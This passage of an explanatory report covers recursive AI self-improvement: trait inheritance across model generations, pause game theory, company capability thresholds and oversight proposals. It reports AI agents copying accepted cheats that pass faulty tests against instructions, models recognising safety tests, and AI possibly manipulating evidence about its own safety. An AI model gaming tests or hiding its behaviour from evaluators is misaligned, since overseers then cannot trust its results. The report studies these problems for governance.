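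Restarting from the original model helps keep a trait from growing, but it doesn't remove a trait that the data carries. Vo and colleagues restarted from the original model every time, and the love of owls still lasted ten generations. A company that keeps updating the same model on user ratings runs a greater risk of traits growing, especially traits that users like, such as flattery.

### How cheating spreads by example

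Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct program failed. They were told not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

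In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Ninety-four percent of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The same kind of copying had occurred in Google DeepMind's simulated mathematics conference, but Vaid could change one detail at a time to find out what caused the copying.

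Approval was part of the reason agents copied cheats. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Even a rejected cheat shows other agents a way to pass the test. Vaid suggests studying whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help, which seems sensible.

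Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the record had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent copied an accepted one. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

There is less evidence that the habit lasts. When agents went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The model's weights never changed, so starting a new conversation could remove most of the effect. Nobody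 knows what would happen if accepted cheats went into the next model's training data.

Models also differ a great deal. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time, which shows that a model can resist this kind of bad example. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so the result doesn't establish that one company's models are generally more honest.

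### Have newer models inherited more flaws?

Published safety results don't show newer models getting consistently worse, as they should if flaws were steadily accumulating. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared how often harmful prompts succeeded across successive releases from four model families. The success rate rose by 8 percent for GPT models and 10 percent for Claude models, but fell by 7 percent for Pixtral and 5 percent for Qwen. In 2025, Anthropic nearly eliminated one kind of misbehaviour by adding training data aimed at it.

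Some research systems have improved without becoming less aligned. *SAHOO* (2026) describes a method that monitors several signs of drift while a model improves itself. On three types of task, quality rose and alignment stayed stable. The method had not yet been tested against a system trying to evade it.

These results fit the view that developers can correct flaws as they go, but they only cover behaviour that somebody measured. Comparisons between versions are also less reliable if one version is better at recognising a test. Lermen cites Anthropic figures showing that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in about 1 percent of automated safety checks, and Opus 4.7 in about 9 percent. A better score for Opus 4.7 could therefore be partly due to it recognising tests more often.

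### From small experiments to a leading model

The experiments on training mostly used small models, a few thousand examples and one planted trait, which usually nobody was trying to remove. A leading company trains on far more varied data, tests each model extensively and fixes many of the problems it finds, all of which should weaken an inherited flaw. But its models may write the data, score the answers and help choose the changes, so the same flaw could enter a successor in several ways at once. Vo and colleagues note that no one has tested whether hidden traits from several sources dilute or reinforce one another.

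Vaid's teams were artificial in a different way, because no program could pass all the tests without cheating. This made cheating unusually tempting. Real AI research also has many flawed tests, such as the GPU benchmarks that produced false speed records, but most can still be passed without cheating. The 94 percent figure is therefore better evidence of how strongly agents respond to an accepted cheat than of how often they would cheat at an AI company.

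Both expectations about flaws could turn out to be right, for different kinds of flaw. Developers can test for flattery or a willingness to write harmful code, so the table's rows with correction are the best guide to those flaws. Nobody will deliberately correct a flaw that no test reveals, though training may happen to weaken or strengthen it. *Scalable oversight at Resolution* gives a reason to expect more undetected flaws. Human writing now helps models learn good judgement, but it offers less guidance as they take on work that people can't do.

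An experiment over at least ten generations could show which kind matters more. One team would plant several good and bad traits in a starting model and keep the list secret. A second team would set up chains of models in which each model writes training data for its successor, scores the successor's answers and recommends which changes to adopt. Each successor would start from the original model in some chains and from the previous model in others. In half the chains of each type, the second team would also test for flaws and fix any it found. The first team would then measure the planted traits in every generation, using tests that neither the models nor the second team had seen.

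The experiment would need to measure how strong each trait is, not just whether it survives. Over ten generations, a trait with a 98 percent chance of surviving each step lasts 82 percent of the time, and one with a 99.5 percent chance lasts 95 percent of the time. Telling these apart by survival alone would take about 85 chains of each kind. Measuring strength could take far fewer, so researchers could run the full experiment on small models and then check two or three generations of a company's real training process. If the hidden flaws faded even in chains that nobody corrected, compounding would be much less of a worry. If they lasted or grew while results on the second team's own tests kept improving, researchers could learn little from good safety scores about what a successor had inherited.

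## Will developers and states hold back while rivals continue?

A developer that pauses to search several generations of models for hidden flaws may fall behind one that doesn't. Its willingness to pause depends partly on how dangerous it thinks the next step is and partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

### A game with two players

The game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, models the problem as a simple game. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that starts it gains a benefit of 1, but each process that either player starts does expected damage of *r* to both. The value of *r* is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do to each player. For example, if that damage would be ten times the benefit, an *r* of 3/4 means a 7.5 percent chance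 of disaster.

Suppose *r* is 3/4 and the risks add up, so two processes are twice as dangerous as one. If only player A goes ahead, A gets 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, and player B gets −3/4. If both go ahead, each gets 1 − 2 × 3/4 = −1/2. If neither does, each gets 0. A does better by going ahead whatever B does, because 1/4 is more than 0 and −1/2 is more than −3/4. The same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both go ahead and each get −1/2, although both would have preferred 0.

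The table shows A's payoffs in this case and three others that Conitzer works through.

| Assumption | Both go ahead | Only A does | Only B does | Neither does | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up, *r* = 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 | Go ahead |
| Risks add up, *r* = 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 | Go ahead |
| Risks add up, *r* = 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Hold back |
| A second process adds no risk, *r* = 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Do the same as B |

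When the players' risks add together, going ahead changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does. A player gains by going ahead if *r* is below 1, and both players gain from the race if *r* is below 1/2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. If *r* is above 1, a player should hold back even if its rival doesn't. Many people who want to stop self-improvement think the risk is far above that level. If developers agreed, and the risks did add together, the developers would have no incentive to race.

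The last row covers the case where self-improvement either always leads to disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone. But if one lights them anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too, since the house will burn down or not regardless. Conitzer thinks people could end up in this position through habit, if they had always lit small candles safely and kept lighting candles when only large ones were available.

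In this version, a player unsure about its rival should go ahead if the chance that the rival will do so is above 1 − 1/*r*. This threshold is one in three when *r* is 3/2 and nine in ten when *r* is 10. Greater danger makes restraint easier, but a player certain that its rival will go ahead should still do the same.

Conitzer expects the truth to be between the two versions. If a second process adds half as much risk as the first and *r* is 3/2, the best choice is still to do what the rival does. If it adds more than two-thirds as much, holding back is best in every case.

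In the game, both players face the same *r*, but in practice a company may believe that its own process would be safer than its rival's, which gives it another reason to go ahead. The risk in the game is also fixed. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on how developers build AI, and is not a set chance of disaster like a roll of the dice. If he is right, a developer can lower *r* by taking more time, so it has options between racing and stopping.

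Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Investors' enthusiasm for AI could therefore make restraint harder even if everyone in the industry became more worried.

### What the companies have said and done

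In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but this was not a binding promise. In July, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they could be close to automating AI research, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not yet ask any company to slow down.

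Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September so that safety measures could catch up. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports his warning that swarms of rogue agents might seize control of the internet, perhaps within six months. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already told his staff that the company was open to slowing down with other leading laboratories, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). He now agreed publicly that "we need to pace the frontier", in a reply quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). He also matched Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators employee-level access. He said the change of focus would have a downside but would be worth it to keep confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’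 AI Development* (2026)).

Both companies then signed a White House accord on 29 September, along with Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement that leaves the companies to police themselves, with outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Amodei said it was only "a start". On the same day, OpenAI unveiled products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

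On 30 November, eleven days after its stock market debut, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The first stage of training will start in January at the earliest (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Amodei said the company would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no particular incident had caused the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

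Hours later, Altman called for limits on superintelligence and said these limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. But he also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company will give up some time without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It is weaker evidence of a slowdown in research. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, most of the freed computing power went to other models, and Anthropic could similarly keep improving its methods while one training run is delayed. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His statement makes it less likely that Anthropic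 would push for a joint pause, though a company can doubt that one will happen and still be willing to join it.

### What 20 countries asked for

The heads-of-state statement began when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted other leaders, and Canada's Mark Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in" (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, *Wall Street Journal*, 2026). On 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which says AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

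Its 22 signatories that day were Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, and leaders or foreign ministers from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

The signatories want companies to test their models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. They don't ask anyone to slow down, which is why Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute responded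 by demanding immediate limits on self-improvement.

Neither the United States nor China was among the signatories. Most of the countries that signed would suffer from a disaster but have, in Conitzer's terms, no button to press, because the leading developers are elsewhere. Støre complained that he heard the American president say that only beating China mattered.

France was also missing from the September list, but it published a follow-up on 9 November. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), participants committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also called for immediate results on verification. Such results could help make a pause possible later, but the call doesn't commit any country to one.

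### What a verified pause would need

Coordination could be very valuable if the risk is high. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares a race with a common rule for all developers. In its model, the rule reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 5.8 percent in one case and from 25 percent to 3.8 percent in another. These figures are not forecasts, and surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of only 5 to 10 percent.

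Anthropic says a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to accept the same conditions and be able to check that the others had stopped.

Suppose the trigger for holding back were a company's AI progress reaching twice its earlier rate. METR's analyses of Anthropic's progress gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, so each side could pick the one that suited it. The parties would have to agree on the method before anyone knew the result.

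The condition for lifting the pause may be even harder to settle. In October 2026, at an event run by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which self-improvement should go ahead. One person left because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing security holes in software to making sure AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they were imagining very different outcomes. People who expect better hacking tools will not accept the same safety test as people who expect an AI beyond human understanding.

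The adjudicator would have to apply these conditions when billions of dollars depended on the answer. A company has an interest in the result, and so does a government whose companies are in the lead. The international institution in the September statement could adjudicate, but it is still only a proposal.

### Finding hidden training

Anthropic compares the problem with arms control and concludes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. A large data centre is hard to hide, but it looks the same from outside whether its chips are running a model for customers or training a successor. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a class of missiles, which inspectors could count. A pause would ban one use of machines that companies would keep running for other purposes. Anthropic adds that verification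 systems for other technologies took decades to build, and that AI developers don't have that long.

Inspection is more realistic because computing power is concentrated. Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and training a leading model takes a very large number of them, so governments could track sales and inspect the largest sites. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch. The system did so with no further help, but the resulting model was poor, which he attributes largely to its small size. Many more people can therefore run the training process than have the computing power to produce a leading model.

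This advantage would shrink during a long pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frontier training run takes 100,000 chips three months. A company that could hide only 10,000 chips would need 30 months. But Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year. If that continued, a company that waited a year before starting would then need only ten months. Pausing research on algorithms as well would prevent this, but a few researchers testing ideas on small models are much harder to find than a large training run.

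The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that nobody can verify frontier capability, which "sinks the pause". This is a strong objection to a treaty that limits model capability, but a weaker one to a pause on large training runs, because inspectors could check how companies use their chips without measuring what the resulting models can do.

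Inspections wouldn't have to catch every violation to deter cheating. In Conitzer's prisoner's dilemma, if both players have agreed to hold back, one that cheats without being caught gains 1/4. If the other player finds out and goes ahead too, the cheater gets −1/2. A player therefore gains on average from cheating only if the chance of detection is below one in three. If *r* is 0.6 instead of 3/4, the chance of detection has to be at least two in three to deter cheating. Inspections therefore have to be more reliable when the players think self-improvement is less dangerous.

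This calculation assumes that the other player would respond to a violation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how growing computing power and the cost of monitoring limit how long a pause can last, shows how that assumption can fail. In one scenario, cooperating through a 36-month pause carries a 2.3 percent risk, while racing from the start carries an 80 percent risk. The leading country would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation by starting such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable, so even perfect monitoring would not deter cheating.

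Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the threat becomes believable. At the model's standard monitoring cost, the agreement can then last until month 10.4. If the risk from racing is only 28 percent, the threat is believable from the start, but both sides have less to gain from cooperating and the agreement holds for only about three days. Halving the monitoring cost extends the three days to 5.3 months. The exact dates depend on the model's assumptions, but the results are a good reason for governments to develop cheaper monitoring before they need it.

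### Antitrust law

Antitrust law is also an obstacle for American companies that want to slow down together. It lets competitors reach the same decision separately but generally forbids them to agree to restrict what they produce. Constantin (2026) reported on 12 September, in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, that Amodei therefore wanted a waiver from the US government so that companies could coordinate.

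A broad antitrust waiver could also help the largest companies keep prices high or competitors out. A narrow one might be enough to let companies share test results or warn one another about incidents. It would probably help less with a joint pause, because "we will stop if you stop" closely resembles an offer to restrict output. A government could avoid this problem by ordering the pause itself, since the companies would then be obeying the law instead of making a deal. Antitrust law is therefore a better argument for public rules than against slowing down. But neither a waiver nor an order from the US government would stop developers in other countries.

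### Pausing alone

A company can pause by itself without an antitrust waiver or an inspection system. Anthropic agrees that it could do this immediately but thinks pausing alone would accomplish much less than a joint pause, because another company would take the lead and the world would still have no process for deciding what to do next.

For example, if a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six, the frontier stands still for at most three months before the rival takes the lead. In a related case in June 2026, Anthropic took its strongest models out of service for all users on orders from the US Commerce Department, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Anthropic pointed out that people could already reproduce the vulnerability in question on rival systems.

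*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more hopeful account. It models two profit-seeking firms that would both lose all their future profits in a disaster. In the strategy it studies, the firm that is behind always races. The leader goes a certain distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. If the two firms draw level, both pause, unless they are already too far beyond the safe level, in which case both race. In the model, a firm can benefit even from pausing alone, because its rival also has reason to avoid disaster, but only if the rival takes the danger seriously. Pausing alone works better if the firms act early.

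Conitzer's game helps explain why people disagree about pausing alone. In the version where a second process adds no risk and *r* is 3/2, a company that convinces its rival it has stopped gives the rival a reason to stop too, because the rival would get −1/2 by going ahead alone and 0 by holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma version, the rival goes ahead anyway because it gains 1/4. The pause still halves the expected damage to everyone else, because there is one dangerous process instead of two, but it lowers the pausing company's own payoff from −1/2 to −3/4.

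A pause by one company does not reduce the danger if a rival carries on and a second process alongside the rival's would add no risk. The pause could increase the danger if the rival is also less careful. Anthropic's six-week delay may provide a little evidence about how rivals behave. If other leading developers postpone training runs too, one company's restraint may be encouraging theirs, though they could have unrelated reasons for a delay. If they use the six weeks to catch up, Anthropic's doubts about pausing alone will look better founded.

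## Can thresholds, approvals and laws keep decisions with people?

Few developers are likely to stop for long while their rivals carry on, so most proposals for keeping people in charge set rules for ongoing work. Some are companies' own promises, some would require approval before a company builds a successor system, and others are laws or draft laws. Whether any of them keeps decisions with people depends on who sees the evidence, who can stop the work and how fast they can act.

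### What the companies have promised

A capability threshold is a level of ability or speed at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have at least one for AI that does AI research. The table compares the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, so its present rules may be stricter than those of 2025.

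| Threshold | Trigger | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its researchers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Stronger security, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments and public risk reports |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Stronger security |
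| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI outperforms human research scientists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
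| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Still stronger security, and the same review |

Only OpenAI's Critical level calls for a halt, and it also requires the largest speedup, with progress about five times as fast as in 2024. Anthropic's threshold requires the pace only to double. Google DeepMind's review before internal use matters because a model can start work on its successor long before it is released to the public.

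All three companies collect the evidence about their own progress and decide for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold. A company can act quickly on what it finds, as OpenAI did in August when it restricted work on its Astra models. But if a company concludes that no action is needed, outsiders usually have no way to check that conclusion.

### Crossing Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's threshold is the best test of how such a promise works, because the company now says it has crossed it. The threshold requires the rate of AI progress as a whole to double, not each researcher's output. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for ninefold growth overall. Doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth, or two ordinary years' progress in one. Anthropic compares the present rate with the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations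 of models without much help from AI. To meet the threshold, the company must also think the trend will probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic has had trouble settling on this definition. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025 and reworded it in February, April and July 2026. The July change excludes cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI restores the old rate, then AI has doubled the rate of progress but the company hasn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without getting faster. The distinction is sensible, but the company was still changing the threshold as it came close to reaching it.

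The first dispute about the evidence concerned Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that the model had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. In its risk report that month, the company argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the model automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on both the report and non-public material.

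METR accepted the conclusion but found the argument inadequate. Besides its doubts about the staff survey, METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It was reassured by its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a whole field. An outside reviewer with its own evidence was therefore useful, though the reassurance came partly from what happened after the model's release.

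By the summer the estimates were much closer to the threshold. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covered the position on 15 July and said that AI was making the company's research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, as Brinsa describes it, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

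In November the question moved quickly:

- On 2 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it might soon reach the threshold. It was still assessing the data and had not found that any current model exceeded it, as 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reported.
- On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it called their early warning threshold.
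- On 9 November, the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- On 10 November, a second amendment to the prospectus announced that Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Cotra had already concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

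The determination came 118 days after the August report's coverage date. If AI progress was running at twice its old rate, the company made nearly eight months of progress at the old rate in that time. Even Anthropic's private estimate was close to the threshold, so this doesn't mean that it concealed a crossing it was sure of. But it told the public that the threshold had not yet been crossed while privately thinking that it quite possibly had. The clearest answer came in a prospectus, where misleading investors carries legal penalties.

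### What crossing it changes

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. An earlier version of the policy committed the company to stop training if AI reached a certain level, unless it could be sure of safety. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said such promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

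*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of Anthropic's change to its policy, argues that people had misread the old version as binding. Anthropic could always revise it, and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Both descriptions can be accurate. A company that can rewrite a promise when it becomes hard to keep has told the public what it intends, but hasn't given anyone else the power to enforce it.

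Anthropic's present policy separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its plans include ambitious security projects and what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical development work and uses AI to look for dangerous behaviour by people or models. The recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that neither state-backed attackers nor its own staff, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these standards alone.

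It has promised delays only in certain situations, which depend on its competitors. The table's last row describes what the other two leave out.

| Situation once Anthropic has a model above the threshold | Promised response |
|---|---|
| There is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic loses its lead |
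| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor is close behind and its safety is poor or unknown | No promised delay, though Anthropic says it would consider one |

The last situation is also the one that most worries people who fear a race. That situation may be the usual one, because Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

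The people who decide are mostly inside Anthropic. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, approve each risk report and any resulting plans, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals create the same risk anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report. This is a real check, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the improvement loop, which gives everyone with shares a reason to approve.

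Anthropic's policy lets outsiders comment on its decisions but not block them. It requires an external review when a risk report covers a model above the threshold and the report's redactions would prevent a safety researcher from judging its conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly complete version and can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted version and can report violations anonymously.

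These terms are better than some in earlier reviews. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They had only the company's internal report to work from. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* adds that the trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

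METR got much more access for its November assessment, though it neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Brinsa reports that METR controlled its methods and conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details could help rivals. If he is right, publishing everything would be a mistake, and it would be better to show the full evidence to someone with the authority to act on it.

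Reporting under the policy is also slow compared with the research. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. But it plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Such a model could therefore work on its successor for 16 days before outsiders read anything about it, even if Anthropic recognised the risk on the first day. External review might come months later, because the policy requires it only for full risk reports.

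Anthropic may tighten these rules. According to 杨, Anthropic said in the first prospectus amendment that it was considering a policy change to preserve human control and had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding. But Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed the July version as current (Anthropic, 2026).

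### Who would approve a successor

Company thresholds are mostly based on how capable AI is or how fast it is improving, while approval schemes are based on what an AI system is allowed to change. The approval approach is in line with Jackson's work at the Institute for Security and Technology on which arrangements need stronger safeguards. The same model might need few restrictions when it tidies up code but many when it changes how its successor learns.

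Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) suggests that a company's directors ask its managers whether the system can alter its own code or training procedures from one release to the next without human review of each material change. It also suggests asking whether the company's logs are good enough to reconstruct those changes. For A-Evolve-Training, which revised training recipes for four rounds with no person in the loop, the answer to the first question would be yes. At a company like Anthropic, the answer depends heavily on which changes count as material. If engineers make 8,000 code changes a month, people have 80 to review when 1 percent count as material and 1,600 when 20 percent do.

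A Chinese proposal from July 2026 replaces this yes-or-no question with five levels. It comes from a newspaper column, not from the government, and was republished in Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026). The article criticises Anthropic and OpenAI for regulating according to a model's abilities without breaking the improvement loop itself into parts. The last column of the table shows where some existing systems would probably fall.

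| Level | What AI does | Requirements | Likely example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with ordinary development | Nothing extra | A coding assistant that an engineer directs |
| 2 | Optimises towards a fixed target | Isolation and logs | AlphaEvolve |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Limited access to resources, and external tests | The agents in Anthropic's April 2026 safety experiment |
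| 4 | Does most of the research process | A special licence and continuous audits | None publicly known; Claude leads about 26 percent of Anthropic's research |
| 5 | Improves itself fully | No unsupervised development in principle; the highest security and a joint international assessment for every experiment | None |

At levels 1 and 2 the company decides almost everything. At level 3 outsiders test the results, and from level 4 an authority can refuse permission before the work starts. Reviewing the work before it starts is better than waiting for a finished model, but it gives a company that wants to avoid a licence a strong incentive to have its work classed as level 3. The system would also need a reliable way to measure what share of research AI does.

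The proposal also has "gates" that control what AI may modify, which resources it may use, how evaluation works and what goes into use. People would have to approve every major change. The most distinctive gate prevents one system from handling the whole loop, so an AI that designed a change could not also judge it. Anthropic would have trouble meeting a strict version of this rule in its own measurements, because Claude often judges the work of other copies of Claude. Companies would also need liability insurance matched to their level, which would give insurers a reason to examine the risk.

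The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, explain that a moratorium would be the obvious response to self-improvement, but that they see no prospect of the agreement and verification it would need. They therefore want a structure that lets automated research continue and keeps certain decisions with people:

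- Before a project starts, the company's researchers sort the AI's expected actions by risk. Routine work goes ahead at full speed.
- For anything harder to reverse, such as a change to the next model's training or tests, people must read a written case and sign it off.
- Creating a successor or promoting it into use always needs human sign-off.
- Any of several monitoring systems can freeze a run, but only a person on an external review panel can restart it.
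- The panel reports to a government body and can bypass the company's board.

This plan gives outsiders much more power than Anthropic's policy does. They would have their own copy of the record of the AI's actions, and nobody inside the company could overrule a freeze. The work would also stop at machine speed, whereas METR's conclusions about the July models took until November. One of the monitoring systems would come from a different AI provider so it wouldn't share the research model's blind spots. Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the company agrees or the law requires it. A developer would have good reason to refuse if the other provider were a competitor.

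Restarting would be much slower than stopping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents take a million actions a day and the monitors wrongly freeze one in 10,000. The panel would have to review 100 false alarms a day. At half an hour each, that is 50 hours of work, or more than six people full-time. If each review took half a working day, the panel would need 50 people. The company would then press for less sensitive monitors, and a panel that was falling behind might agree.

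Human sign-off also means little if the person signing doesn't understand the successor, so a company could combine the plan with comprehension audits.

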